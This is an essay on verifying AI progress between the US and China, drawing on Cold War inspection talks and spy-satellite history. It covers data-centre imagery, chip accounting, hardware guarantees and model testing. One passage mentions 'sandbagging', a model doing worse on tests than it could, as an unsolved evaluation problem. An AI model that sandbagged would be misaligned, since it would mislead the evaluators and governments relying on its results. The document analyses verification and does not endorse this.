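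The State Department's later summary credits the conference with "significant progress on technical issues". This seems generous unless it refers to progress among the Western experts. Foster counted their unanimity as a gain, along with some useful intelligence on Soviet military thinking.

### What the American experts brought home

The first lesson in the missile experts' memo to Wiesner was about communications. An inspector who saw a launch would have to alert his government within minutes, and the government would have to be sure that the message was really from him. The experts did not think they could call early warning of a missile attack "technically feasible" until somebody had tried it. If fast communications proved impossible, they wrote, limits on the missiles might be the only answer. They also didn't know whether Soviet missiles would be fixed or mobile, which made it hard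 to design an inspection system.

Kistiakowsky's doubts were more serious. According to the *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower* in *Foreign Relations of the United States*, he admitted after the conference that he had privately grown more and more worried while his delegation presented papers on the value of inspection. The inspection system would have shown the Soviets the location, readiness and protection of American striking forces. If it then failed to give warning, the Soviets would have gained a great deal and the United States very little. He added that nobody could see a way to monitor missile-carrying submarines.

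The scientists and officers in the delegation concluded that inspection was worthwhile only if combined with arms limits. Kistiakowsky suggested limiting the number of aircraft in the air at once, the total number of missiles, and the number of submarines on station. Inspectors could then take weeks to count missiles and check whether forces had fallen to the agreed level and stayed there, whereas a warning of an imminent missile launch would be useless if it came an hour late.

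Albert Wohlstetter, who advised the delegation, expressed a similar view of observation in the January 1959 version of his RAND paper. Even the best camera, he wrote, cannot "disclose an intention from 40,000 feet". A photograph can show a missile base but not what its crew intends, and a bomber looks the same on a training flight as on its way to war. He still thought that partial agreements on inspection and limits might help, as long as nobody relied on them instead of well-protected retaliatory forces. He had written a first version in 1958, so the essay may reflect views he already held before Geneva as much as what he learned there.

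Foster said the participants agreed that resuming the talks on the same narrow basis would be useless. The Joint Chiefs were less persuaded. In *Memorandum From Twining to McElroy*, Twining (1959) accepted that any new conference would need different terms of reference. But on limits to the readiness of American forces, the chiefs wanted officials to study only how to counter other countries' proposals.

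### What talks on AI would have to settle first

Politics best explains how the talks ended, since both governments had made the important decisions before the experts met. *Letter From Killian to Herter* forwarded a memo in which the President's Science Advisory Committee recalled the Soviet delegates' "unalterable opposition" to even discussing monitoring without limits on arms. The American insistence on a purely technical discussion was also political, because the Joint Chiefs had fought for it partly to keep arms limits out of the talks.

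Looser instructions might have produced a better conversation, but probably not an agreement. By the end, Kistiakowsky and Kuznetsov both believed that inspection needed to come with limits on arms, but Kistiakowsky was thinking of a cap on the number of missiles, while Kuznetsov wanted to abolish nuclear weapons and close America's foreign bases.

Talks on AI could have the same problem. The dialogue that the United States and China agreed to open in 2026 would not get far if one government sent engineers to discuss how to test models and the other sent diplomats to discuss export controls on chips. Before the experts meet, each government has to decide whether it wants an answer to the question, and whether its delegates may discuss what its specialists think matters most.

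The lack of a shared definition did nearly as much damage and would probably have wrecked the conference even if the politics had been easier. "AI breakthrough" is about as vague as "surprise attack" was. Officials in Washington might want warning that a Chinese laboratory had matched the best American models with a tenth of the chips, while officials in Beijing might want warning that an American company had handed most of its research over to AI. Tests of the Chinese laboratory's newest model, together with records of the chips used to train it, could reveal the first event. To detect the second, inspectors might need to know how much of its computing power the company gives to AI systems doing research. If each government can name the event it fears and something observable that would reveal it, engineers can start working out whether the instruments are good enough. Otherwise, the engineers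 will end up like the missile experts in Geneva, who had a paper but nobody to discuss it with. Even a joint report on AI by scientists from many countries can't make up for their governments' failure to agree on the question.

Missiles were also changing the problem faster than diplomats could negotiate. The August report allowed about two years between the first talks and the first inspection. A similar delay could ruin an agreement on AI. Suppose two governments agree to report every training run above 10^26 operations, and better methods then cut the computation needed for a given capability by two-thirds each year. After two years, a laboratory could train an equally capable model with about 1.1 × 10^25 operations and would not have to report it. Negotiators therefore need to ask whether what they plan to observe will still reveal a breakthrough when the agreement takes effect.

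An agreement can survive changes in technology, though. Hardtack II showed that the test-detection experts had got an important number wrong, but they had also agreed on what to do when instrument readings were inconclusive. An AI agreement might last longer if it specified what happens when a result is unclear, for instance by letting inspectors demand further tests, instead of relying on a threshold alone.

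The Americans feared that inspection would help an attacker choose targets, but they kept this to themselves, so it did not cause the breakdown. The science advisers shared Kistiakowsky's worry, so the Americans might have regretted it if the conference had succeeded. With AI inspections, each government would have to consider what a rival could do with the inspectors' notes if relations collapsed the following week. A total count of chips would reveal little, but a plan of the cooling system and backup power supply would be very useful to a saboteur.

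Some practical problems had less to do with the Soviets. The advisers estimated that comprehensive inspection might need tens of thousands of staff, and suggested checking a random sample of forces instead, as factories do with their products. They worried that false alarms from the system might raise the tensions it was meant to lower. They also wanted a permanent staff to work on such questions, because the United States had relied on groups hastily assembled for each conference. Kistiakowsky had noticed that the Soviet delegates, whose government had kept a strong disarmament team since the Second World War, spotted the weak points in Western proposals at once.

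He told Eisenhower that everything so far had been done on paper, and wanted the military to test inspection in exercises. The American group in Geneva had already proposed a small pilot system inside the United States. A government could test AI inspection in the same way by sending its own inspectors into a domestic laboratory and seeing whether they noticed, without being told, what the researchers had discovered.

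## Spy satellites: observation that both sides came to tolerate

In August 1960, less than two years after the Geneva experts' talks ended, an American satellite sent back a capsule of film with photographs of the Soviet Union. Moscow had not agreed to this, and no treaty allowed it. By 1972 the two governments had promised not to interfere with each other's satellites, although the clause did not mention satellites by name.

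### A Soviet satellite sets the precedent

The Chicago Convention of 1944 clearly gave every state sovereignty over the air above its territory. The Soviet Union did not join until 1970 but took the rule seriously, because its leaders remembered that the Luftwaffe had photographed its targets before devastating the Soviet air force in June 1941. After Khrushchev refused Open Skies, Eisenhower sent U-2 spy planes. Soviet radar tracked them from the start and Moscow protested, but they flew too high for Soviet missiles to reach.

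Space had no such rule, and when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik on 4 October 1957, it asked no country's permission to pass overhead. The American public was alarmed, but *From U-2 to CORONA* (Sislin and Caddell, 2017) shows that officials were privately rather pleased. Four days after the launch, Donald Quarles remarked at a meeting with Eisenhower that Sputnik had established "the international characteristic of orbital space". Those present agreed that the United States would learn much more from free use of space than the Soviets would. Lawyers went on arguing about where airspace ended, and one Soviet scholar suggested that Sputnik did not fly over other countries because they were turning underneath it.

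On 1 May 1960 the Soviets finally shot down a U-2 with a missile and captured its pilot, Francis Gary Powers. At a summit in Paris that month, Khrushchev demanded an apology. The French president, Charles de Gaulle, pointed out that Soviet satellites crossed France every day without his permission. Khrushchev replied that he objected only to craft with a man aboard, and Eisenhower wrote "most interesting" in his notes.

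On 20 August the front page of the New York Times reported that Powers had been sentenced to prison and that an Air Force plane had caught a space capsule in mid-air. The capsule held the first pictures from CORONA, a secret satellite programme. According to *Secrecy and U.S. Satellite Reconnaissance, 1958-1976* (Richelson, 2007), the one-day mission produced more pictures of the Soviet Union than four years of U-2 flights.

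### The Soviet objection fades

Khrushchev's remark in Paris did not settle Soviet policy. In 1962 a Soviet draft declaration at the United Nations called spying from orbit incompatible with humanity's aims in space, and in September 1963 the Soviet ambassador was still trying to have it banned.

In private, Khrushchev was much more relaxed. In July 1962 he told the American ambassador that he had seen Soviet satellite pictures of airfields and factories, but that they did not show what the planes were for or what the factories made, so a country could always hide what mattered. In May 1964 he told an American journalist that he would be delighted to swap photographs of airfields with President Johnson.

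The Soviets softened their public position in late 1963, when they let the United Nations agree on general principles of space law that left out reconnaissance. The CIA's *Possible Disclosure of Satellite Reconnaissance* said they had "relaxed (but not abandoned)" their demand for a ban. Thomas Hughes, who ran the State Department's intelligence bureau, suspected that Moscow was withholding public recognition to use in later bargaining.

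The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security* describes how the Kennedy administration sought rules that would protect the military uses of space it valued and prevent those it feared. In 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union renounced nuclear weapons in orbit. This probably made spy satellites easier to tolerate, since a government that no longer expects bombs overhead has less reason to fear a satellite. By January 1964 American officials thought that satellite reconnaissance had become acceptable in practice, though not in law.

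### The promises of 1972

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty ruled out national claims to space. According to *Antisatellite Warfare without Nuclear Risk*, both superpowers interpreted the treaty as protecting satellites used for purposes such as early warning and verification.

More explicit protection came from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in November 1969. Each side would use its own instruments to check that the other was keeping to the limits, without admitting inspectors. The negotiators called these instruments "national technical means" to avoid mentioning spy satellites. The Space Review's *Arms control and satellites* reports that by December 1970 the Soviets had indicated they wanted to protect their own satellites too.

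Under Article XII of the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, signed in May 1972, each side would use its national technical means to check compliance, in line with international law. Neither would interfere with the other's means or use "deliberate concealment measures" that impeded verification. The Interim Agreement on offensive missiles, signed the same day, contained the same commitments.

The rule against concealment did not require either country to change its current construction practices. A shipyard that had always built submarines under a roof could keep it, but a government that put up a new roof to stop satellites from counting its missile launchers would be breaking the treaty.

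The negotiators left some things vague. The Americans had planned to state for the record that the treaty did not require anyone to change how they used their satellites, and the Soviets had agreed not to respond. In February 1972 the Soviets said they would instead reply that Article XII was sufficient. An officer at the National Reconnaissance Office (NRO), which ran the American satellites, worried that Moscow might one day use the ambiguity to challenge them.

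NRO officials also worried that the negotiators expected too much of satellites. The treaty limited each country to two sites for missiles that shoot down other missiles, and a satellite could easily spot a third. It was much harder to tell whether the Soviets were secretly upgrading the SA-5, an anti-aircraft missile, to shoot down missiles too.

### Why Moscow put up with it

The historian John Lewis Gaddis called this arrangement a "reconnaissance satellite regime" in *The Long Peace* (1987) and considered it important to the stability of superpower relations. A regime here is a set of rules, written or unwritten, that states follow. Gaddis wrote before the American government had released most of its records on the subject, but the later documents support the idea that the practice preceded the treaty.

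The sources are less clear about why the Soviets tolerated American spy satellites. At first they had little choice, because they could not track the satellites, let alone hit one. That explains their tolerance in 1960 better than in 1972, since the Soviet Union tested anti-satellite weapons in October 1970. Bateman (2020), in *America Can Protect Its Satellites Without Kinetic Space Weapons*, quotes a CIA director's warning in 1978 that the "Russians can kill us in space". American Heritage credits both superpowers with declining to deploy such weapons. That is too generous, but they did refrain from shooting down each other's satellites, and by the 1970s they did so by choice.

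The best explanation is that the Soviets had satellites of their own. Both countries were photographing each other from orbit by 1962, and Moscow's campaign for a ban weakened in 1963. A ban would have ended Soviet satellite photography too, and a fight over satellites would have endangered those Moscow wanted for communications, navigation and missile warning. Sislin and Caddell conclude that both governments expected to gain more than they would lose from free access to space.

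Reassurance probably mattered less at first. CORONA's early pictures helped show Washington that the "missile gap" it had feared was in its own favour, which can't have reassured Moscow. Satellite pictures became more useful to the Soviets once both sides wanted treaties, because they could not rely on a limit on American missile defences without a way to check it.

American discretion made the satellites easier for Moscow to accept. An intelligence estimate of August 1960 warned that if Washington admitted to them, Moscow would have to react. In 1962 the Pentagon put all its military space programmes under the same secrecy so that the reconnaissance satellites would not stand out ("at night all cats are grey"), and the government did not officially acknowledge satellite reconnaissance until 1978. Richard Leghorn, whose company made CORONA's cameras, objected that secrecy made the satellites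 look like espionage, and in 1969 NASA proposed an openly acknowledged satellite for checking treaties. The case for secrecy relied heavily on American predictions of how the Soviets would react, so it is hard to know how much discretion contributed.

### Watching AI from outside

Commercial satellite pictures are the nearest equivalent for AI to CORONA's pictures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts their price at between about $15 and several hundred dollars per square kilometre. Analysts look for cooling equipment, which usually sits on the roof or beside the building because a large AI data centre gives off so much heat. They also look for rows of backup generators and an electrical substation.

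Such pictures can reveal that a company has exaggerated. In April 2025 the developer of a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced that the steel structures were complete, but a picture taken less than three weeks earlier showed that the builders had not finished the foundations. Pictures are less useful once a building is finished, because little changes on the outside.

A second method is to count chips. Analysts often convert chips into "H100-equivalents", the number of Nvidia's H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that China has legally bought more than 460,000 H100-equivalents from foreign suppliers, with a 90% range of 395,000 to 570,000. But legal sales figures leave out some chips. According to RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC made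 about 3 million dies, the pieces of silicon that contain a chip's circuits, that reached Huawei through a Chinese proxy company. RAND estimates their combined computing power at about a million H100s, more than twice ChinaTalk's figure for legal purchases.

Governments can also test a rival's released models, as Raschka did when he compared the best Chinese and American ones. They can test an open-weight model in private, and its developer can't take it back. Testing a closed model requires an account, which the developer can refuse or shut down. Neither kind of test reveals what a laboratory has not released.

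### How Epoch AI arrived at 7%

In November 2026, Epoch AI estimated the capacity of a Huawei data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Huawei is China's largest developer of AI chips, and the site is one of the country's largest for AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) puts its capacity at about 7% of that of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI reached this estimate through a series of steps, without counting the chips on site, and *Huawei Horinger* (Epoch AI, 2026) sets out some of those steps in more detail.

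| Step | Evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Find the AI buildings | Finished buildings with dense cooling equipment | 4 buildings |
| Estimate the power available for computing | Type, size and number of cooling units | 286 megawatts |
| Allow for empty racks | Reported occupancy of about 76% | about 216 megawatts |
| Leave out the building not yet in use | No sign that it is operating | 170 megawatts |
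| Infer the chips | Huawei's estimated sales, with a four-month delay | 105,000 Ascend 910C and 8,000 Ascend 910B |
| Convert to a common unit | Each 910C equals about 0.76 of an H100 | 81,000 H100-equivalents |
| Compare with Colossus 2 | About 1.1 million H100-equivalents | about 7% |

The analysts excluded one zone of the campus because its buildings, though nearly identical to the others, had too few cooling towers for modern AI chips. They judged that three of the other buildings were running, based partly on what looked like water vapour above a cooling tower and on coloured "ghosts" in the pictures, which show that a fan was turning.

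The second step depends on a statistical model that Epoch AI built from the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. Epoch AI's *Methodology* warns that a unit's true capacity could be twice or half what the model predicts, depending on how the owner runs it. The model has been more accurate in practice, and 80% of its power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. At a Google site in Omaha, its estimate almost exactly matched the cooling capacity listed in a permit. But at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, the analysts mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and got 1.5 gigawatts, which is unrealistic for a building of that size.

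The later steps add more uncertainty. The 76% occupancy rate describes the wider Horinger district, so Huawei's racks could be fuller or emptier. Nobody outside knows for certain which chips are in them. Cottier and Bye therefore give a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the figure for Colossus 2 is right, that range puts Horinger at 3% to 13% of its computing capacity.

The 1.1 million figure for Colossus 2 is also an estimate. A table from Epoch AI lists it as a projection for July 2026, up from 560,000 in April. If the site had not grown after April, Horinger would have been about 14% of its size. Horinger is therefore almost certainly much smaller than Colossus 2, but the 7% is only a rough figure.

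It also compares two sites, not two countries. China could have many medium-sized data centres and no giant ones. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) notes that published estimates of China's data centre capacity differ by a factor of 15. Its own count of more than 1,000 facilities comes to over 24 gigawatts, against 56 in the United States. That makes the gap look much smaller, although those totals include a lot of ordinary computing.

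### What tolerance would require

The Cold War suggests that the United States and China might come to accept being watched in this way if observers don't humiliate the country they are watching, both sides can watch each other, and neither interferes with the other's observation.

The first condition may be hard to meet for AI. The NRO kept its pictures secret, but Epoch AI publishes its estimates, and journalists report them in headlines. Mainenti (2026), in *O grande centro de IA da Huawei visto por satélite*, told Brazilian readers that China has the energy but still lacks the chips, and that Huawei's largest AI data centre is 14 times smaller than the world's largest. American sites get similar treatment. In January 2026, Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity* used satellite pictures to contradict claims about the site. Most of the sites in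 Epoch AI's database are also in the United States, so Beijing would struggle to argue that the group is singling China out. An estimate would be more embarrassing if an American president quoted it in a speech.

The second condition is easier to meet, at least for buildings. Both countries have their own imaging satellites, and a Chinese analyst can also read American building and air-quality permits online.

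Not interfering would mean leaving the other side's satellites alone, and perhaps not pressing commercial companies to withhold their pictures. The two countries would also need a rule on concealment, which could borrow the 1972 exception for existing practices. For example, Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of AI chips. Amazon designed it that way for its own reasons, so the exception would let the company keep building it. The exception would not apply to a company that covered its cooling towers so that nobody could count them, or put up fake ones.

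Dispersing the chips would be harder to counter. Epoch AI says its methods can miss data centres below 100 megawatts. At Horinger's efficiency, a Chinese equivalent of Colossus 2 would need about 2,300 megawatts, which Huawei could spread over two dozen sites just below that size. The sites would also need about 1.4 million Ascend 910C chips in total, but Epoch AI estimates Huawei had sold only 907,000 by the end of March 2026. An analyst who missed the buildings might therefore still notice the chips, unless they had come through a proxy, as TSMC's did.

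A government might also disperse its chips to protect them from attack, as Mazarr recommends. From outside, this could look exactly like an attempt to hide a breakthrough. Nuclear submarines posed a similar problem. Their safety depended on hiding at sea, but satellites could count them in port. Governments could likewise leave data centres open to view during construction, when pictures reveal the most, and protect them afterwards.

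Tolerance would also break down if either government treated every attempt to look as espionage. Buying a satellite picture is different from bribing an engineer, but a nervous security service might punish both. Testing models is harder to judge, because a rival can use a model's answers to train a copy as well as to measure its abilities. If companies closed every account they suspected of copying, they would shut out some honest testers too.

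Observers could also go further than the other side will tolerate. Epoch AI sometimes uses drones to film data centres and measure their heat. China would probably treat a drone over Inner Mongolia much as the Soviet Union treated the U-2, even though the drone has no pilot.

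## What can be observed of AI progress, and by what methods

A satellite can show that a data centre is running, but a government needs a spy or the owner's help to learn what the chips inside are doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) conclude that states can't reliably learn the details of each other's computing on their own. They see the most promise in cooperative verification, in which the state under scrutiny helps to prove that it is keeping an agreement.

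A report led from Oxford University rates several types of agreement by whether states could verify them now and after five years of serious effort. Rules about what data centres may compute and agreements to detect and respond to AI emergencies are both rated "no" now. After five years, the rules reach "yes", but the emergency agreements reach only "maybe". Warning of a breakthrough is closer to the emergency case, because observers may not know what a breakthrough will look like, whereas inspectors checking a rule know what would break it.

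Large things that are hard to move, such as data centres and power lines, are the easiest to observe. It is harder to learn how much compute goes into each training run, what a finished model can do, and how a laboratory uses its unreleased models. A new method that only a few researchers know about is the hardest to observe.

### Data centres and power

Governments could declare their large data centres, with the chips and power supply of each, and let inspectors visit. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei's Horinger site ranged from 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Inspectors counting chips on site could replace that range with a nearly exact number. Site visits could not rule out undeclared data centres, so inspectors would also have to compare the declared totals with factory output, sales records and electricity use.

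*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) describes an arms control precedent for the tedious work of monitoring AI. Thirty Americans lived beside a Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for thirteen years and watched every truck that left it. The paper studied 33 arms control treaties and found that when a treaty has only two members, they inspect each other 95% of the time. International bodies with their own inspectors use remote monitoring eight or nine times as often. For an AI treaty with many members, the paper recommends continuous monitoring of power grids, chip exports and cloud services, with visits when something looks odd. It also recommends that some inspections start automatically, because states have tended not to demand one when the suspect has a powerful patron.

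Governments could easily afford good inspectors if they were willing to exceed their own pay scales. According to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier laboratories may earn $500,000 to $3 million. At $3 million each, thirty engineers would cost $90 million a year. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You) puts the company's bill for compute and infrastructure at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026 alone.

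### The compute spent on a training run

How much warning a training run gives depends partly on how long it lasts. If an H100 chip performs about 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, roughly 40% of its theoretical maximum, a run of 10^26 operations would take about 70 million chip-hours.

| Where the run takes place | H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 operations |
|---|---|---|
| A cluster of 25,000 chips | 25,000 | about 4 months |
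| A 100-megawatt site as efficient as Horinger | about 48,000 | about 2 months |
| Horinger | 81,000 | about 5 weeks |
| Colossus 2 | 1.1 million | under 3 days |

These times are idealised because no company would give every chip on a giant site to one run. Even so, inspectors who visited Colossus 2 once a month could easily miss a run of this size.

Records could fill the gaps between visits. Data centres log how busy their chips are and how much data moves between them. Training a large model leaves a distinctive pattern in these logs because thousands of chips must keep exchanging results, whereas chips that answer customers' questions work in much smaller groups. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a hypothetical agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size before it began. A joint secretariat would compare the declarations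 with chip inventories and tamper-evident records. The agreement would not restrict what either side trained, as long as the other knew when a large run was under way.

A laboratory could split a run between several sites. Harack and colleagues assume that this will reduce efficiency only slightly, so the records would have to cover small data centres too.

An inspector who doubted the records could repeat some of the training. A laboratory saves copies of a model at regular intervals during training. The inspector would pick two consecutive copies at random, retrain the earlier one on the same data, and check that the result matched the later one. If a laboratory had falsified 5% of the 1,000 intervals in a run, repeating 60 of them would catch at least one false interval with about 95% probability, using 6% of the original compute.

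No laboratory would hand its model and data to a rival so that the rival could check a declared run by repeating it. Harack and colleagues propose that a data centre verified by both sides could do the check without revealing what it was working on. Repeating a declared run also doesn't show what other chips were doing in the same weeks, so the records would have to account for every chip.

### Chips that report on their own use

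Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe AI hardware that would keep its own records. A small "guarantee processor" would sit beside each AI chip, inside an enclosure that disables the device if anyone tampers with it. The processor could, for example, certify to the other side that the chip had been used only for declared runs, without giving them the model.

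Both sides would have to trust the processor. A government might suspect its rival of building in a hidden weakness, as people have long speculated that America's National Security Agency did with two encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest designing the processor jointly, with each side justifying every choice to the other. If relations were too bad for that, each bloc could make its own processor, and every device would carry both and lock if their outputs differed.

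They give 5% to 10% of a chip's cost as an example of an acceptable price for all this. If Anthropic's whole budget for compute and infrastructure, now close to $40 billion a year, were spent on chips, 5% would be $2 billion. That is far more than human inspectors would cost, but the industry could afford it.

Someone would also have to check the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose thorough tests of one finished device in every thousand. If a manufacturer had compromised n devices, the chance of at least one turning up in the sample would be

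1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ,

which is 63% for 1,000 devices and over 99% for 5,000. To complete a secret run of 10^26 operations in three months, a state would need about 32,000 chips, so it would almost certainly get caught at this stage. The sample is little use against a thief who wants to copy a finished model, because one compromised device may be enough and the testers would miss it 99.9% of the time.

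Aarne and Petrie think a basic version could spread fairly quickly, but a very high degree of assurance would take longer. Harack and colleagues think verification hardware could make rules about data centres checkable within a few years if governments try hard. In the meantime, companies will keep using very large numbers of chips without guarantee processors, which inspectors would have to register and monitor in some other way.

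### What a finished model can do

Compute records show how much computing went into a model, but not what the model can do. To measure that, two governments could agree on a set of tests and run them on each other's best models. Any single test soon becomes too easy to distinguish the best models from the rest. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) combines many tests into one scale, so that models can be compared even if they never took the same tests. It finds that the scale can detect a rapid acceleration in AI progress.

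The tests are weakest at the frontier, where a breakthrough would appear. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that METR could say only that Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks that would take a person "at least" 16 hours, because METR had few harder tasks. Harack and colleagues list "sandbagging", in which a model does worse than it could, among the unsolved problems of testing. Results also go out of date because, as Daley points out, a model can gain new abilities without a new training run if its owner lets it reason for longer.

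Public models are also a poor guide to private ones. Kaplan's December essay charted three unreleased Anthropic models, dated August, September and November 2026, as the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 noticed in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's best released model. The August model was still private in December, so a foreign government testing only public models would have been more than three months out of date.

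The essay was mainly about pretraining loss, the measure of text compression that OpenAI had published in November. According to Kaplan, researchers can use it to forecast a model's strength. It looks well suited to mutual transparency because a single number can show progress without revealing how the laboratory achieved it.

Pretraining loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which a model learns to solve problems and write code. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), three successive Claude Sonnet models had nearly the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a better loss than its o3 model but scored 137 to o3's 149. A government that watched only pretraining loss would have missed the arrival of reasoning models. It would also struggle to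 compare companies, because they measure loss on different texts.

### How a laboratory uses its unreleased models

If AI is speeding up AI research, the evidence is inside the laboratories. Anthropic has proposed that companies publish how much of their AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee their AI agents, and how they divide their compute. Anthropic also plans to embed outside evaluators and give them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams.

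METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal evidence that the public cannot see, and estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, gives METR's range as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. A rival government might be alarmed by a threefold speedup but not by one of 1.3 times.

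Better access might not narrow the range much. METR says that much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations and that Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure about it. The published version also omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, which Anthropic removed because it might help competitors. A foreign government would therefore have to take METR's word for the conclusion.

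Inspectors could also interview staff. In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and the median respondent said AI let them produce about four times as much. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) reviewed a different staff survey, from Anthropic's February risk report, and judged it weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also shown that people are bad at estimating such gains. Interviews are probably better for finding out what a laboratory is working on than for measuring how fast it is progressing.

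### Methods that only a few people know

A new training method may exist only as a few pages of code. Nobody can count it or photograph it, so an observer has to look for its effects.

OpenAI's loss figures show what such an effect might look like. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted a line to the figures, leaving out an internal model, and found a sharp bend in February 2026. The measure had been falling by about 0.022 a year before the bend and fell by about 0.156 a year afterwards, seven times as fast. An observer with access could have seen within months that something had changed, but outsiders did not see the figures until November.

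The meaning of the bend is less clear. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that public information explains most of it. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and one of its leaders had described a model from around March as two years of research coming together at once. On this account, the curve shows a company clearing a backlog rather than making a sudden discovery. gw does not claim to be sure of this, but if it is right, a foreign analyst who saw only the curve could easily have raised a false alarm.

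Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, point out two further problems. A company could manipulate its loss figures, so auditors might have to read its training algorithms and data, and would then learn the methods that reporting a single number was supposed to keep secret. A company can also leave newly discovered methods unused, and these could pile up for months without affecting any curve, then produce a very fast jump.

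When other methods cannot detect a breakthrough, people who know about it may still report it. A whistleblower channel gives them a safe way to contact an outside body that can judge what they report. It works best for secrets that many people share. Suppose each person who knows a secret has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year. If 500 people know, there is a 99% chance that someone will report it, but if 20 people know, the chance is only 18%. Researchers may also see no reason to report a method that merely makes training cheaper, since it would not look like wrongdoing.

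### Is it enough to watch compute?

Most proposals for monitoring AI start with compute because chips, unlike algorithms, are physical. One proposal, Plan A, would make new algorithms public, on the assumption that monitors would watch every cluster large enough to use them.

Kaplan has said that algorithmic progress was the main source of recent gains and that most 2026 Claude models took fewer than 10^26 operations. This seriously challenges this approach, especially since some of those models advanced the frontier. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that the figure includes reinforcement learning and calls it really bad news for agreements that rely on checking compute. By the estimates in the table above, a 100-megawatt site could do 10^26 operations in about two months, and Epoch AI says its satellite methods can miss sites smaller than 100 megawatts. A state that knew Anthropic's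 methods could therefore train a model comparable to most of the 2026 Claude models in a building that outside analysts had overlooked.

A lower threshold would help for a while. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a limit of 10^26 FLOPs would miss some capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10^25 for regulating large developers. Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, better methods would cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months. A lower threshold would also produce many more reports of ordinary runs, which would be false alarms like the seagulls on Schelling's radar.

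Vladimir Nesov's reply to backslashN gives good reason to doubt this pessimism. McCandlish's statement about compute covers only "most" of the Claude models released in 2026, so the strongest may have used more than 10^26 operations. Nesov guesses that Claude Fable 5.0 took about 3 × 10^26 and that methods found since then would cut this by a factor of three, so matching it would still take about 10^26.

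The more important reply is that research itself needs compute. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

software progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45.

If AI quadruples the labour and compute stays the same, progress is about 2.1 times as fast. If compute quadruples as well, progress is four times as fast. A laboratory would need about 66 times as much labour to speed up progress tenfold without more compute. METR had attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Tadepalli argues that AI's share falls below half after accounting for the extra compute a company will buy when its researchers become more productive.

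New methods often need large experiments too. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives a hypothetical example of a technique that improves efficiency by 10% in a run of 10^20 operations and fourfold in a run of 10^25. A laboratory would have to test such a technique at large scale to learn how good it was. Davidson doubts that this would slow a runaway acceleration in research much, but the large experiments would give a monitor more to observe.

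Kaplan accepts that compute is still perhaps the most important resource for AI research, so the two sides disagree less than they seem to. A monitor would learn more from a laboratory's total compute, and from how much of it goes to research, than from the size of its largest training run. At $2 per chip-hour, a run of 10^26 operations would cost about $140 million, less than 2% of what Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in a single quarter. Some of the rest pays for serving customers, but much of it presumably pays for research. Knowing a laboratory's total and research compute would help a rival estimate how fast it could exploit a discovery, but not whether it had made one.

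### How much warning each method could give

The times below are rough inferences from the figures in this section, and they assume that the laboratory cooperates.

| Method | An unexpected discovery | AI speeding up research | Sudden use of an existing capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures and visits to data centres | None | Perhaps a year, while new sites are under construction | None |
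| Chip records or attesting hardware | Days to months, once a large run begins | Weeks, if the records separate research from customer service | Little or none |
| Re-running samples | None | None | None |
| Tests of unreleased models | Weeks to months before release, once a model uses the discovery | Weeks to months, from one round of tests to the next | Possibly months, if the tests cover the capability |
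| Evaluators inside the laboratory | Possibly months, if they see research results | Weeks to months | Possibly months |
| Whistleblowers | Unpredictable | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |

Re-running checks a declaration after the event, so it gives no warning by itself, but without it nobody could rely on the records.

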